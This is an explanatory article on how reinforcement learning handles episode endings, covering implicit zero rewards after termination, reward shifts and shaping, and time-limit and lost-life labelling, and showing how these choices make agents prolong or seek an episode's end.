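# Episode termination, reward sign and learned survival or suicide in reinforcement learning agents

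## How reinforcement learning scores an episode and its end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Training often comes in episodes. A game runs until the player loses, a simulated robot walks until it falls, or a maze run stops at the exit, and then the task starts over. Programs trained this way sometimes prolong an episode that their designers wanted to end, and sometimes rush to end one, even by failing. Much of this behaviour comes from how the usual sum of rewards accounts for the time after an episode ends. In the theory of idealised agents, the same accounting can determine whether an agent avoids or seeks its own destruction.

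### A robot that walks or falls

The field calls the learner the *agent* and everything the agent acts on the *environment*. One standard environment is *Walker2D*, from the widely used software library Gymnasium. It simulates a flat two-legged figure with seven body parts joined by six hinges. At each *time step*, the agent receives 17 numbers that describe the *state* of the body (heights, angles, speeds) and picks an *action*, which is a torque for each hinge. The simulator then computes the next 0.008 seconds of motion and returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions, and it gives either the torques to apply in each state or the probabilities of applying them. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

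The walker's reward at each step has three terms. The robot gets 1 if it is still upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, which is negative when it walks backwards. The third term subtracts a small penalty for effort, which never exceeds 0.006 at the default settings. A robot walking forward at one metre per second therefore gets just under 2 per step.

"Upright" has a precise meaning here. The torso must stay between 0.8 and 2.0 metres off the ground and must not tilt by more than one radian, about 57 degrees. When the robot leaves either range the episode ends, and the next one begins with the robot back on its feet. (There is also a limit of 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, but a time limit is a different sort of ending and brings complications of its own.)

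### Return, discounting and value

An agent that looked only at the next reward would learn to lunge. What it maximises instead is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards from now on, usually with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose the robot takes three steps that earn 2 each and falls on the fourth, which still earns 1 because the torso was moving forward during the fall. With γ = 1 (no discounting), the return is 7. With γ = 0.9, it is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + 0.729, or about 6.15.

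If the reward is the same number r on every step forever, and γ is below 1, the return is a geometric series that sums to r/(1 − γ). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses this textbook result to show how an endless sum can stay finite. A walker that earns 2 per step and never falls has a return of 20 when γ is 0.9 and 200 when γ is 0.99.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, interprets the discount factor γ another way, as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step, or one per cent when γ = 0.99. The probability that the interaction is still going after k steps is then γ^k, which is also the weight the formula puts on a reward k steps away. An agent that discounts therefore behaves like one that doesn't discount but might be stopped at any step, provided that the reward after stopping is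 zero. Discounting can thus represent an ending with no further reward even when the task isn't divided into episodes.

The agent can't know its return in advance because falls depend partly on chance. The *value* of a state is the agent's average return if it starts there and follows a given policy. For example, a stumbling walker might fall on the next step half the time, earning 1 and nothing more. The other half of the time, it recovers and earns 2 per step forever, a return of 20 when γ = 0.9. The value of the stumbling state is the average of 1 and 20, which is 10.5. Most learning methods estimate such values in some form and shift the policy towards actions that lead to higher values.

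### Tasks that end and tasks that don't

The walker's task is *episodic*: it has a final step, even though nobody knows beforehand when that step will come. Other tasks are *continuing*. A controller that keeps a chemical plant at the right temperature has no natural last step, and its sum of rewards runs on without limit. Without discounting that sum can be infinite, which makes it useless for comparing policies, and this is one reason for having γ at all. (Some researchers drop the sum for continuing tasks and maximise the average reward per step.)

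The standard way to write the return for both kinds of task as one infinite sum is to treat an episode as if it never stops. When the robot falls, it enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave and in which every further step gives a reward of zero. The four-step walk above becomes the endless sequence 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The added zeros leave the return at 7, or 6.15 with discounting.

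The absorbing state is only one way to represent the end of an episode. In *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, White (2016) objected that, taken literally, it never lets the agent start another episode, so in practice the software has to move the agent back to the beginning. White instead lets the discount γ vary from one transition to the next and sets it to zero on the transition that ends the episode. In White's example, a chain of three states, every step gives a reward of −1 and a step to the right from the last state finishes the task. In the classical version, that step leads to an absorbing state. In White's version, it leads back to the first state with a discount of zero, so nothing that happens afterwards counts towards the return. An agent that always moves right gets a return of −3 in both versions.

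Anything that happens after an ending has no influence on what the agent learns to do before it. White showed this with a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and deliver them. The taxi receives a penalty for each step and a small extra penalty for turning, which doubles once the passenger is aboard. When White made the pickup a full ending, with a discount of zero, the taxi learned to reach the passenger with as few turns as possible. This left it facing the wrong way, so it had to make more turns at the doubled penalty and finished with a total of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup, the later penalties had a small influence on the route to the passenger. The taxi arrived at a better angle and finished with −7.7, the best possible total. This small difference came entirely from the discount the designer set at the pickup, since the streets and the penalties were the same.

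### The reward nobody writes down

In the absorbing-state picture, the agent receives a reward of zero forever after the episode ends. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) call the reward after the end the *death reward* in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They compared an environment that at some point stops sending the agent anything with one that moves the agent into a permanent state with a death reward of zero. Every policy has the same value in both. An agent whose environment can stop sending it anything therefore behaves as though its death reward were zero, although no such number appears in its model.

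While an episode is running, a typical learner moves its estimate of the current state's value towards the reward it just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. When the environment signals that the episode has ended, the code drops the second term, which implicitly assigns zero reward to everything after the end. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noted in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, a paper on learning from demonstrations, that researchers often assign this zero without saying so.

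Zero is a mathematically convenient choice for the reward on each step after termination. It is the only constant that leaves the episode's finite sum of rewards unchanged, and the only one that works without discounting, because with γ = 1 any other constant would add up to plus or minus infinity. But nothing about walking implies that a fallen robot is exactly as well off as a robot that earns 0 on every step.

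The return for a given route depends on what the designer decides should happen after the agent arrives. In *Lecture 1* of a course on reinforcement learning, Zhao uses a grid in which the agent makes four moves to a target cell and earns 1 for arriving. If the episode stops there, the return with γ = 0.9 is 0.729. Zhao prefers to treat the target as an ordinary cell, where the agent can stay and earn 1 again on every later step, which raises the return for the same route to 7.29.

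The stumbling walker's value also depends on the death reward, and was 10.5 when that reward was zero. If the death reward is −1 per step, the branch in which the robot falls is worth 1 − 9 = −8, and the value of stumbling drops to 6. If it is 2, the same as walking, that branch is worth 19 and the value of stumbling is 19.5, so a fall hardly matters. The reward in the permanent state matters because it determines how good or bad the agent estimates the ending to be. What the agent observes there does not matter, as Martin and colleagues point out, since no action can change anything in that state.

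The death reward is easy to confuse with a *terminal reward*, which is a single reward or penalty given on the step that ends the episode. To discourage falls, a designer might subtract 10 when the robot hits the ground. That penalty is a terminal reward, and the death reward is still zero. In the sequence 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, the 1 is the reward for the final step of the episode, and the zeros after it come from the convention. Gymnasium's walker has no special penalty for falling. Up to version 4, a bug gave the robot the bonus of 1 for being upright even on steps when it wasn't, so with the default settings it received the bonus on the step when it fell. Version 5 fixed the bug.

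With a fixed discount factor below 1, it is possible to convert one into the other. A death reward of d on every step after the end adds up to

γd / (1 − γ)

as seen from the final step, a formula that Kostrikov and colleagues give for folding the endless stay into one lump sum. With γ = 0.99, a death reward of −1 per step is worth the same as a single penalty of −99. Going the other way, a penalty of −10 for falling amounts to a death reward of only about −0.1 per step. The exchange rate moves a lot with γ. The same −1 per step is worth −9 when γ is 0.9 and −999 when γ is 0.999, whereas a one-off penalty of −10 is −10 at the moment of the fall whatever γ is. Someone who adjusts the discount factor to make an agent more far-sighted can therefore change how bad the ending is without meaning to, if the death reward is anything other than zero. And the two are equivalent on paper only. When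 Kostrikov and colleagues tried the lump sum in training, they found it much less stable than letting the learner work out the value of the absorbing state step by step.

### "Death" and "suicide" as shorthand

Researchers describe reinforcement learning agents as dying, surviving or killing themselves. These words refer to how long episodes last and which actions end them, and don't imply that the agent has feelings or any notion of its own existence. For example, in Gymnasium's documentation, the walker is "alive" if the height and tilt of its torso pass a check. Martin and colleagues define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. They call an action suicidal if it makes immediate death certain.

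In practice, the program keeps running after an episode ends. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on dozens of video games in which "death" sends the player back to the start. The agent keeps its learned policy when this happens. In an ordinary episodic setup, rewards from the next attempt don't count towards the return of the current one, so they don't influence the agent's choices in it.

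An episode's score is also calculated the same way whether it ends in failure or success. A robot that falls over and a taxi that delivers its last passenger both enter a state where every later reward is zero, though writers tend to use the word "death" only for the first. Any difference in their scores comes from the rewards along the way and any terminal reward on the last step.

The agent always weighs an ending against the rewards it could have had by continuing, and by default the time after the ending counts as zero. Almost every step of competent walking gives the walker a positive reward, while every step in White's chain gives a negative one. What does an agent learn to do about the ending when all the rewards it can collect beforehand are positive, or when they are all negative?

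## Why the sign of the reward decides whether ending is attractive

The simplest case is an agent that earns the same reward on every step and can end the episode at any time. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small tasks for finding faults in learning software, includes two such tasks. Each has three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two until time runs out, or step into the third, which ends the episode. The tasks differ only in their reward, which is always +1 in one and always −1 in the other. The best policy is to stay as long as possible when the reward is +1 and to leave at once when it is −1.

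Carrying on forever is worth c/(1 − γ), and the time after an ending is worth 0. Since γ is below 1, the denominator is positive and c/(1 − γ) has the same sign as c. Carrying on therefore beats ending when c is positive and loses to it when c is negative. With γ = 0.99, carrying on is worth 100 if c is 1 and −100 if c is −1. (The step that ends the episode may pay c too, but so does the first step of carrying on, so it cancels out of the comparison.)

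Staying for a while and then leaving is never the best plan. An agent that stays for T steps gets

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

As T grows, this sum moves steadily from 0 towards c/(1 − γ), so the best T is the longest available if c is positive and the shortest if c is negative. The size of c doesn't affect the choice. If there are no other rewards, −0.001 per step makes ending the episode immediately the best policy, just as −1 does.

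The threshold is zero only because the reward after death is zero. If the absorbing state instead gives a reward of d on every step, the agent compares c/(1 − γ) for continuing with d/(1 − γ) for ending, and does better to continue whenever c is larger than d. The same comparison determines whether AIXI, an idealised theoretical agent, avoids death or seeks it.

### Adding a constant to every reward

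A *reward shift* adds the same constant c to every reward the agent receives before the ending and leaves the death reward unchanged. By the sum above, this adds c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode that lasts T steps, so the gain depends on how long the episode lasts. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, a 10-step episode gains 9.6, a 100-step episode gains 63.4 and an endless one gains 100. Without discounting, the gain is cT.

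In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so their ranking doesn't change. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set this as an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, and then ask what happens if the task is episodic, like running a maze.

Suppose the maze pays 1 for escaping and 0 on every other step. An agent that escapes on step T gets γ^(T−1), which is larger for smaller T, so it should hurry. Now add c to every reward. The return becomes γ^(T−1) + c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which rearranges to

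c/(1 − γ) + γ^T × [1/γ − c/(1 − γ)]

The first term is the same whenever the agent escapes. If the bracket is positive, the return increases with γ^T, so the agent should still escape as early as possible. If it is negative, the agent should never leave. The sign changes at c = (1 − γ)/γ, which is just over 0.01 for γ = 0.99. A shift of 0.02, a fiftieth of the prize, is therefore enough to keep the agent in the maze forever. With that shift, escaping on the tenth step gives a return of 1.10, compared with 2 for never escaping.

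*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the exact condition for a shift to be harmless, which is that all possible continuations from any given state have the same length. Continuing tasks and tasks that always run for a fixed number of steps meet this condition. Episodic tasks usually don't, because the agent's actions affect when the episode ends.

*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) tested such shifts on simulated robots. In one task, balancing a double pendulum on a moving cart, Kobayashi offset the rewards so that they were always positive in one version and always negative in the other, and trained two learning algorithms on each for 2,000 episodes, with 12 repetitions. Both algorithms followed the usual convention of counting nothing after the episode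 ends. Their average scores were 5,501 and 8,662 on the positive version, but about 36 for both on the negative version.

Kobayashi treats this as an estimation error, in which zero is too high a value for a failed state when all the other values are negative. The paper also says that an offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that doesn't hold for a task like this one, where every step is penalized and falling stops the penalties. Falling early maximizes the total shifted reward, so the two algorithms had learned largely optimal behavior for that reward.

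Kobayashi's remedy is to lower the value the learner assigns to any ending it reaches. This raised the scores on the negative version to 6,020 and 8,132. It also lowers the value of endings that count as success, a drawback Kobayashi accepts because the agent then keeps looking for something better.

### Why utility theory doesn't rule this out

Adding 0.02 to every reward in a maze can reverse what the agent should do, which can seem to contradict expected-utility theory. In that theory, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change its choices, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day was warmest. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) includes this positive linear transformation among the changes to a reward that leave the best policy the same.

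A reward shift does not change the zeros that follow termination. Adding 1 to every reward in the falling walker's sequence of 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on should give 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The learner's sequence is instead 3, 3, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on, because the code never generates the zeros and so never adds 1 to them. The agent maximises the return of a whole history, and the shift adds different amounts to histories of different lengths.

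Multiplying every reward in an episodic task by the same positive factor doesn't change which policy is best, because the implicit zero rewards after termination stay zero. Adding a constant can change the best policy, since it shifts the rewards during the episode but not the zeros after it.

### Repairing a shift

The repair is to give the absorbing state its share. Suppose the shift adds c to each of the T rewards in the episode and the absorbing state now also pays c on every step. Seen from the start, the payments after the ending are worth γ^T × c/(1 − γ). The total added is

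c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + γ^T c/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ)

T has dropped out. Every history gains the same amount, as in a continuing task, so the order of the policies can't change.

Most software stops the episode at the ending and doesn't simulate an absorbing state, so the designer can instead add c/(1 − γ) to the reward for the step that enters the ending. This amount replaces the c that the shift would have added to that step, and includes the γc/(1 − γ) that the absorbing state would have contributed afterwards. In the maze with γ = 0.99 and c = 0.02, the amount is 2. Escaping on the tenth step is then worth 2.91 and staying forever is still worth 2, so the gap is 0.91, as it was before the shift.

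When γ = 1, adding c to every reward adds cT to the return of an episode that lasts T steps. No fixed one-time reward can cancel this, because the amount needed depends on T.

### Mixed rewards and prizes for ending

In most tasks, rewards vary from step to step, with some positive and others negative. The agent then has to compare the value of ending with the value of continuing, assuming it acts optimally from then on. The value of ending is b + γd/(1 − γ), where b is the terminal reward and d is the death reward. If b and d are both zero, ending is worth zero, and the sign rule gives the answer whenever all the step rewards have the same sign, even if their sizes differ.

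A single negative reward does not determine whether an agent should end the episode. If an agent receives −1 on each of three steps and 10 on the fourth, its return with γ = 0.9 is −2.71 + 7.29 = 4.58, so it should continue through the losses. If it instead receives 1 on each of three steps and −1 on every step after that, the best choice depends on whether it can leave later. An agent that cannot leave once it starts would get 2.71 − 7.29 = −4.58 by continuing, so it should end the episode immediately. The value of continuing includes the chance to end later, so an agent that can leave at any time should collect the three rewards and then end the episode, for a return of 2.71.

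A large enough terminal reward can make ending attractive even when step rewards are positive, and a large enough terminal penalty can make it unattractive even when they are negative. An agent that receives c per step does better to take a terminal reward of b and stop if b is larger than c/(1 − γ). With c = 1, b has to exceed 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Similarly, with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that can end the episode only by failing will keep going indefinitely only if the penalty for failure exceeds 100. A designer who sets the terminal reward or penalty without calculating this threshold, and later raises γ, can reverse whether the agent prefers to end the episode.

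### The 4×3 grid

In *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a small grid to show how the best policy changes with the reward for staying alive. The grid has four columns and three rows, and the agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square below it is an exit with a reward of −1. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Every square apart from the exits gives the same *living reward*, and there is no discounting.

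The standard living reward is −0.04, so an agent that reaches the good exit after ten steps scores 0.6. Changing the living reward has much of its effect in the squares around the bad exit. The quickest route from the third square of the bottom row to the good exit passes right next to the bad exit, and slipping into it ends the episode at −1.

| Living reward | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about −1.65 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |
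| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1, even past the −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round from the third square of the bottom row |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Never risk falling into the −1 |
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits |

The table leaves gaps because other policies, which differ in a square or two, are best for the values in between.

With the most negative living rewards, the agent heads from the start to the bad exit, which is four moves away, rather than the good one, which is five. As the living reward falls, the last square where the agent switches to the bad exit is the one just left of it, where −1 is one move away and +1 is two. If moves never slipped, the longer route from that square would add one living reward and gain 2, so it would be worth taking until the living reward fell below −2. Slips make the longer route slower and less certain, which brings the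 threshold closer to zero. The textbook gives the threshold as −1.6284, but solving the grid's equations for the value of each square gives −1.6497. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, lecture notes on the same grid, says the agent in that square still heads for the +1 at any living reward below −1.6284. This is correct only between −1.6497 and −1.6284.

At the other extreme, when the penalty per step is less than 0.0221, the best policy in the bottom right corner, directly below the bad exit, is to push down against the outer wall. The agent stays put nine times out of ten and leaves only when it slips left, which takes ten attempts on average. Moving left on purpose is much quicker, but it carries about a one in nine chance of slipping up into the −1 exit before the agent gets clear. The total penalty for ten steps is smaller than the expected loss from that risk.

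If the living reward is above zero, the agent can collect unlimited reward by never leaving, so it avoids both the +1 and −1 exits. The textbook's threshold of exactly zero holds only without discounting. With γ below 1, staying forever at a living reward of R is worth R/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 only if R is more than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, that threshold is 0.01, so an agent that earns 0.005 per step should still take the +1 exit.

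### Endings without discounting

With γ = 1, the theory requires some guarantee that episodes end. Russell and Norvig call a policy *proper* if it is certain to reach a terminal state. In the grid, the best policies are proper when the living reward is negative but not when it is positive.

The classic undiscounted model is the *stochastic shortest path* problem, in which an agent receives a negative reward for each move until it reaches a destination, where all further rewards are zero. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave the usual conditions for it, which are that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has a return of minus infinity from some state. Grześ (2017) makes stronger assumptions in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, allowing γ = 1 without a step limit only if the agent can reach a zero-reward goal from every state and all other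 states give negative rewards. This definition of the problem guarantees that ending is attractive. Adding a constant to every reward can break these conditions. For example, if a maze gives −1 per step and 2 is added to each reward, an agent that wanders forever has an infinite return.

In the 1960s, mathematicians developed separate theories for the two signs of reward. David Blackwell's *positive dynamic programming* covers problems in which no reward is negative, and Ralph Strauch's *negative dynamic programming* covers those in which none is positive. An agent that always picks an action with the highest value is following an optimal policy in a negative problem, but might not be in a positive one. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that gets 1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and that shows no improvement at escaping. Leaving later is worth exactly as much as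 leaving now, so at every step waiting has the same value as leaving. A robot that always waits is therefore picking a highest-value action every time, yet it never escapes and collects no reward.

### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers often add rewards for progress because an agent that gets nothing until it reaches the goal may take a very long time to find it. These additions can accidentally make ending the episode unattractive. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a talk on the paper by Ng and colleagues, uses the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per move and receives 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, a move forward gains 2 and a move back still loses 1. Riding back and forth then gains 1 per round trip without end, so the total eventually exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. Klassen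 quotes a real case from 1998. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards a goal but did not penalise it for heading away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which says roughly how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

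F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the potentials along the path are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still gains 3, but a move back now loses 3, so going back and forth gains nothing from the shaping and loses 2 in ordinary step penalties.

The proof that this *potential-based shaping* is safe is short. Let Q(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. It equals the average of the next reward plus γ times the best Q in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives the same equation with Q − Φ in place of Q and the shaped reward in place of the original. So shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, no other form of added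 reward is guaranteed to be safe. The theorem is still the field's standard reference. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from its guarantee for fixed potentials when comparing twelve families of newer methods, which adapt their guidance during training.

Episodes bring back the problem of the unpaid absorbing state. Grześ added up the shaping rewards over an episode that runs from state s₀ to a final state s_N. Each state in between contributes its potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels, leaving

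γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The second term is the same for every policy because the agent does not control where it starts. The first term depends on where and when the episode ends, which the agent can influence.

In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two endings. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The current state has a potential of 0. With shaping, the first ending is worth 1000γ and the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first, despite its lower reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the two endings are worth 990 and 109.9.

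The proof and the counterexample are compatible because the proof assumes that rewards continue in the absorbing state. An agent that stayed in a final state with potential Φ would receive γΦ − Φ on every further step. The discounted sum of these rewards is −Φ, which cancels the leftover term. Real episodes stop before the agent receives any of them, so an ending with a high potential acts as an unintended bonus, and one with a negative potential acts as an unintended penalty.

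Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero at whatever state the episode ends in. He had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last move, but then the potential of the second-to-last state is left over instead. Aditya Mahajan's lecture notes, *Reward Shaping*, reach an equivalent result by keeping the final potential and subtracting it from the terminal reward, and trace the underlying transformation to work by Evan Porteus in 1975. With γ = 1, all the endings need the same potential, but it doesn't have to be zero, because the leftover term no longer depends on N. With discounting, a shared nonzero potential would still reward the agent for ending early or late.

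Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as potential-based shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If the terminal state has that potential too, the shift can change which policy is optimal. If the terminal state has a potential of zero, the move into it earns an extra c/(1 − γ), which prevents this change. They note that an earlier paper, which used constant shifts to make agents explore more or less, left out the requirement that terminal states have zero potential.

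Even a correct lump can disturb training. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, an untrained agent receives an extra reward of 100 the first time it ends an episode. It hasn't yet learned that continuing is also worth 100 more than before, because that extra reward arrives 1 per step. Müller and Kudenko warn that the agent may concentrate on ending the episode wherever it can or, if the lump is negative, avoid every ending, including the goal. The best policy is the same as before the shift, but the agent may take much longer to find it. Shaping also can't add a reason to finish if the original reward doesn't contain one. If the task gives the same reward for reaching the goal as for any other step, the sign of that reward still determines whether the agent should go there.

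## Which endings count as death to the learner

A flag in the learner's training data marks the end of an episode, and the programmer decides when to set that flag. The same event, such as a clock running out or a player losing a life, can therefore count as death in one program and as an ordinary step in another.

### The termination flag

The flag, written d, enters the usual update of a value estimate. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the learner moves its estimate V(s) towards the target

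r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

The flag d is 1 if the step ends the episode and 0 otherwise. The target estimates the full return using V(s′), the learner's own estimate of the sum of later rewards, so the learner doesn't have to wait for them all to arrive. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*, and the whole method *temporal-difference learning*. Setting d to 1 removes the second term, which is how the code applies the unstated death reward of zero.

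A walker that earns 2 per step and never falls has a value of 200 when γ = 0.99. On an ordinary step, its target is 2 + 0.99 × 200 = 200. If the code sets the termination flag d to 1 on that step, the target is 2, even if the walker is still upright.

### Time limits

Code that treats a time limit as an ending makes this error. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps and the walker can't observe the time. One step in every thousand then has a target of 2, although it looks the same as the others. The value estimate settles at the solution of V = 2 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V, which is 182 instead of 200. With a limit of 50 steps, it settles at 67. The mislabelled limit has the same effect as an extra chance of death on every step, so the agent discounts future reward more heavily than its designer intended.

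Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguished two kinds of time limit in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If the limit is part of the task, as in a match of fixed length, the ending is real and d should be 1, but the agent needs to see how much time is left. If the designer cuts episodes short only to give the agent more varied starting points, the code should keep d at 0 when time runs out, a method they call *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

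In one of their examples, an agent needs to know how much time is left in the episode. It can wait and receive no reward, or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and −1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't time the jump, so it does best never to jump unless the episode is very short.

They also trained three versions of one learner on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, standing still carried none, and episodes stopped after three steps. The standard version, which had no clock and treated the limit as an ending, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. The version with a clock went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stood still. The version with partial-episode bootstrapping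 went for the 50 from anywhere on the grid, which is right if the limit exists only in training.

Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the agent's input on 19 simulated control tasks, which improved results on many of them. The gain was clearest without discounting, where the standard agent often became unstable. With a 300-step limit, a one-legged hopping robot learned to throw itself forward at the end, because a fall after the last step doesn't reduce its reward. That policy is good only if the task really ends at 300 steps. When they bootstrapped at the limit instead, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two simulated hours, from episodes of a few hundred steps.

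With negative rewards, the same mislabelling makes running out of time look good. In another of their grids, every step has a reward of −1 and the limit is 200 steps. If d is 1 at the limit, the final step has a target of −1 wherever the agent is, the same as a step into the goal. The learner used *experience replay*, a common technique that stores past steps and retrains on random samples of them, so the mislabelled steps stayed in its memory. The larger the memory, the worse it learned. With bootstrapping at the limit, it learned much faster and the size of the memory had almost no effect.

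Software has since adopted the distinction. Before version 0.26, the Gym library returned a single "done" signal for every kind of ending, and programmers often used it as d. *Handling Time Limits*, a page in the current Gymnasium documentation, calls this incorrect. The library now returns two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and only "terminated" should remove the bootstrapped term. Termination covers success, failure and any time limit that is part of the task. Truncation covers a stop imposed from outside the task, such as a practical limit on a task that would otherwise run forever. The page also lists a robot going out of bounds as truncation, though another designer might well call that a failure.

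Errors are still possible when termination and truncation have separate signals. Training data often stores one episode directly after another, so the entry after a truncated step may be the first state of a new episode. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast graphics-processor code for reinforcement learning, warns against using that entry's value to estimate the rewards that would have followed the truncated step. Its code requires a separate value estimate for the state where the old episode stopped. It also distinguishes termination and truncation from the end of a batch of data, where recording pauses but the episode continues.

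A related error can distort the evaluation of a finished policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes robot trials that ran out of time and were scored as though the robot would never have succeeded. This *truncation bias* makes the policy look worse than it is. The paper proposes estimating values from part of the data, then using them to fill in how the unfinished trials might have gone.

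### A lost life in a video game

Many Atari games give the player several lives. DQN, with which DeepMind reached human-level scores on many of these games in 2015, set d to 1 during training whenever the player lost a life, even when the game continued. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) calls this detail essential to matching DQN's results. Almost all Atari games give positive rewards, so by the sign rule a future worth zero is worse than continuing, and the agent learns to protect every life.

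Labeling a lost life as terminal can make an agent protect its lives too well. Suppose playing safe is worth 100 points, while sacrificing a life gains 20 points and leaves the rest of the game worth 90. Ignoring discounting, the sacrifice is worth 110 if d stays at 0, but only 20 if the lost life sets d to 1. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) notes that the usual label makes agents risk averse, and ended its own training episodes only at game over or after 50,000 steps. The label also hides how one life affects the next. In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, each new life starts with the bricks that remained at the end of the last.

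The effect of counting a lost life as an ending varies by game. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, a software framework for Atari research, found that it improved scores in some of the simpler games, and cited earlier work in which it lowered them in others. They made game over the default, although the published versions of all four agents in the framework had counted lost lives as endings. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, had recommended using game over alone, partly because lives are game-specific information that a general learner should do without. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compared the two definitions with the same agent and found that scores differed enough to make results from the two incomparable.

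The rule for when a run ends can affect scores even when the models playing aren't learning. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that play from screen images and written instructions. When a run lasted until the game's normal end, a short instruction to survive could change both its length and its score. The benchmark now gives every model 30 seconds and restarts the game immediately if it ends early.

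### When death is a trip back to the start

If the code never sets d to 1, an agent that dies returns to the starting state, s₀, and the target for the fatal step is r + γV(s₀). Whether dying is bad then depends on how the value of s₀ compares with the values of the other states the agent could have reached.

In the large-scale curiosity study by Burda and colleagues, the agents' only reward was their own error in predicting what they would see next, so unfamiliar situations earned more reward. The researchers removed the end-of-episode signal because it can leak information about the task. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the opening of the game. They had seen the opening so often that they could predict it, so it gave almost no reward. In Breakout, each broken brick makes the pattern less familiar, while running out of lives brings back the full wall.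 The agents scored more points than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen.

This arrangement does not penalise death itself. An agent that could perfectly predict the part of the game it was in would lose nothing by dying, and might gain if it could reach somewhere new from the starting point.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used the same idea to make agents bolder. They imagine a player, Alice, attempting a dangerous manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If a game over sets her future return to zero, she may never try it. Her actual loss is the time it takes to play back to the same point. In tests on Montezuma's Revenge with curiosity as the only reward, agents explored more when game over did not cut off their return. One run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

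If the value estimate for game points also continued past game over, an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose, and repeat this endlessly. The researchers therefore trained two value estimates: one for curiosity, which continues past game over, and one for points, which stops there. An agent trained this way found more rooms than one whose estimates both stopped at game over, but scored about the same number of points.

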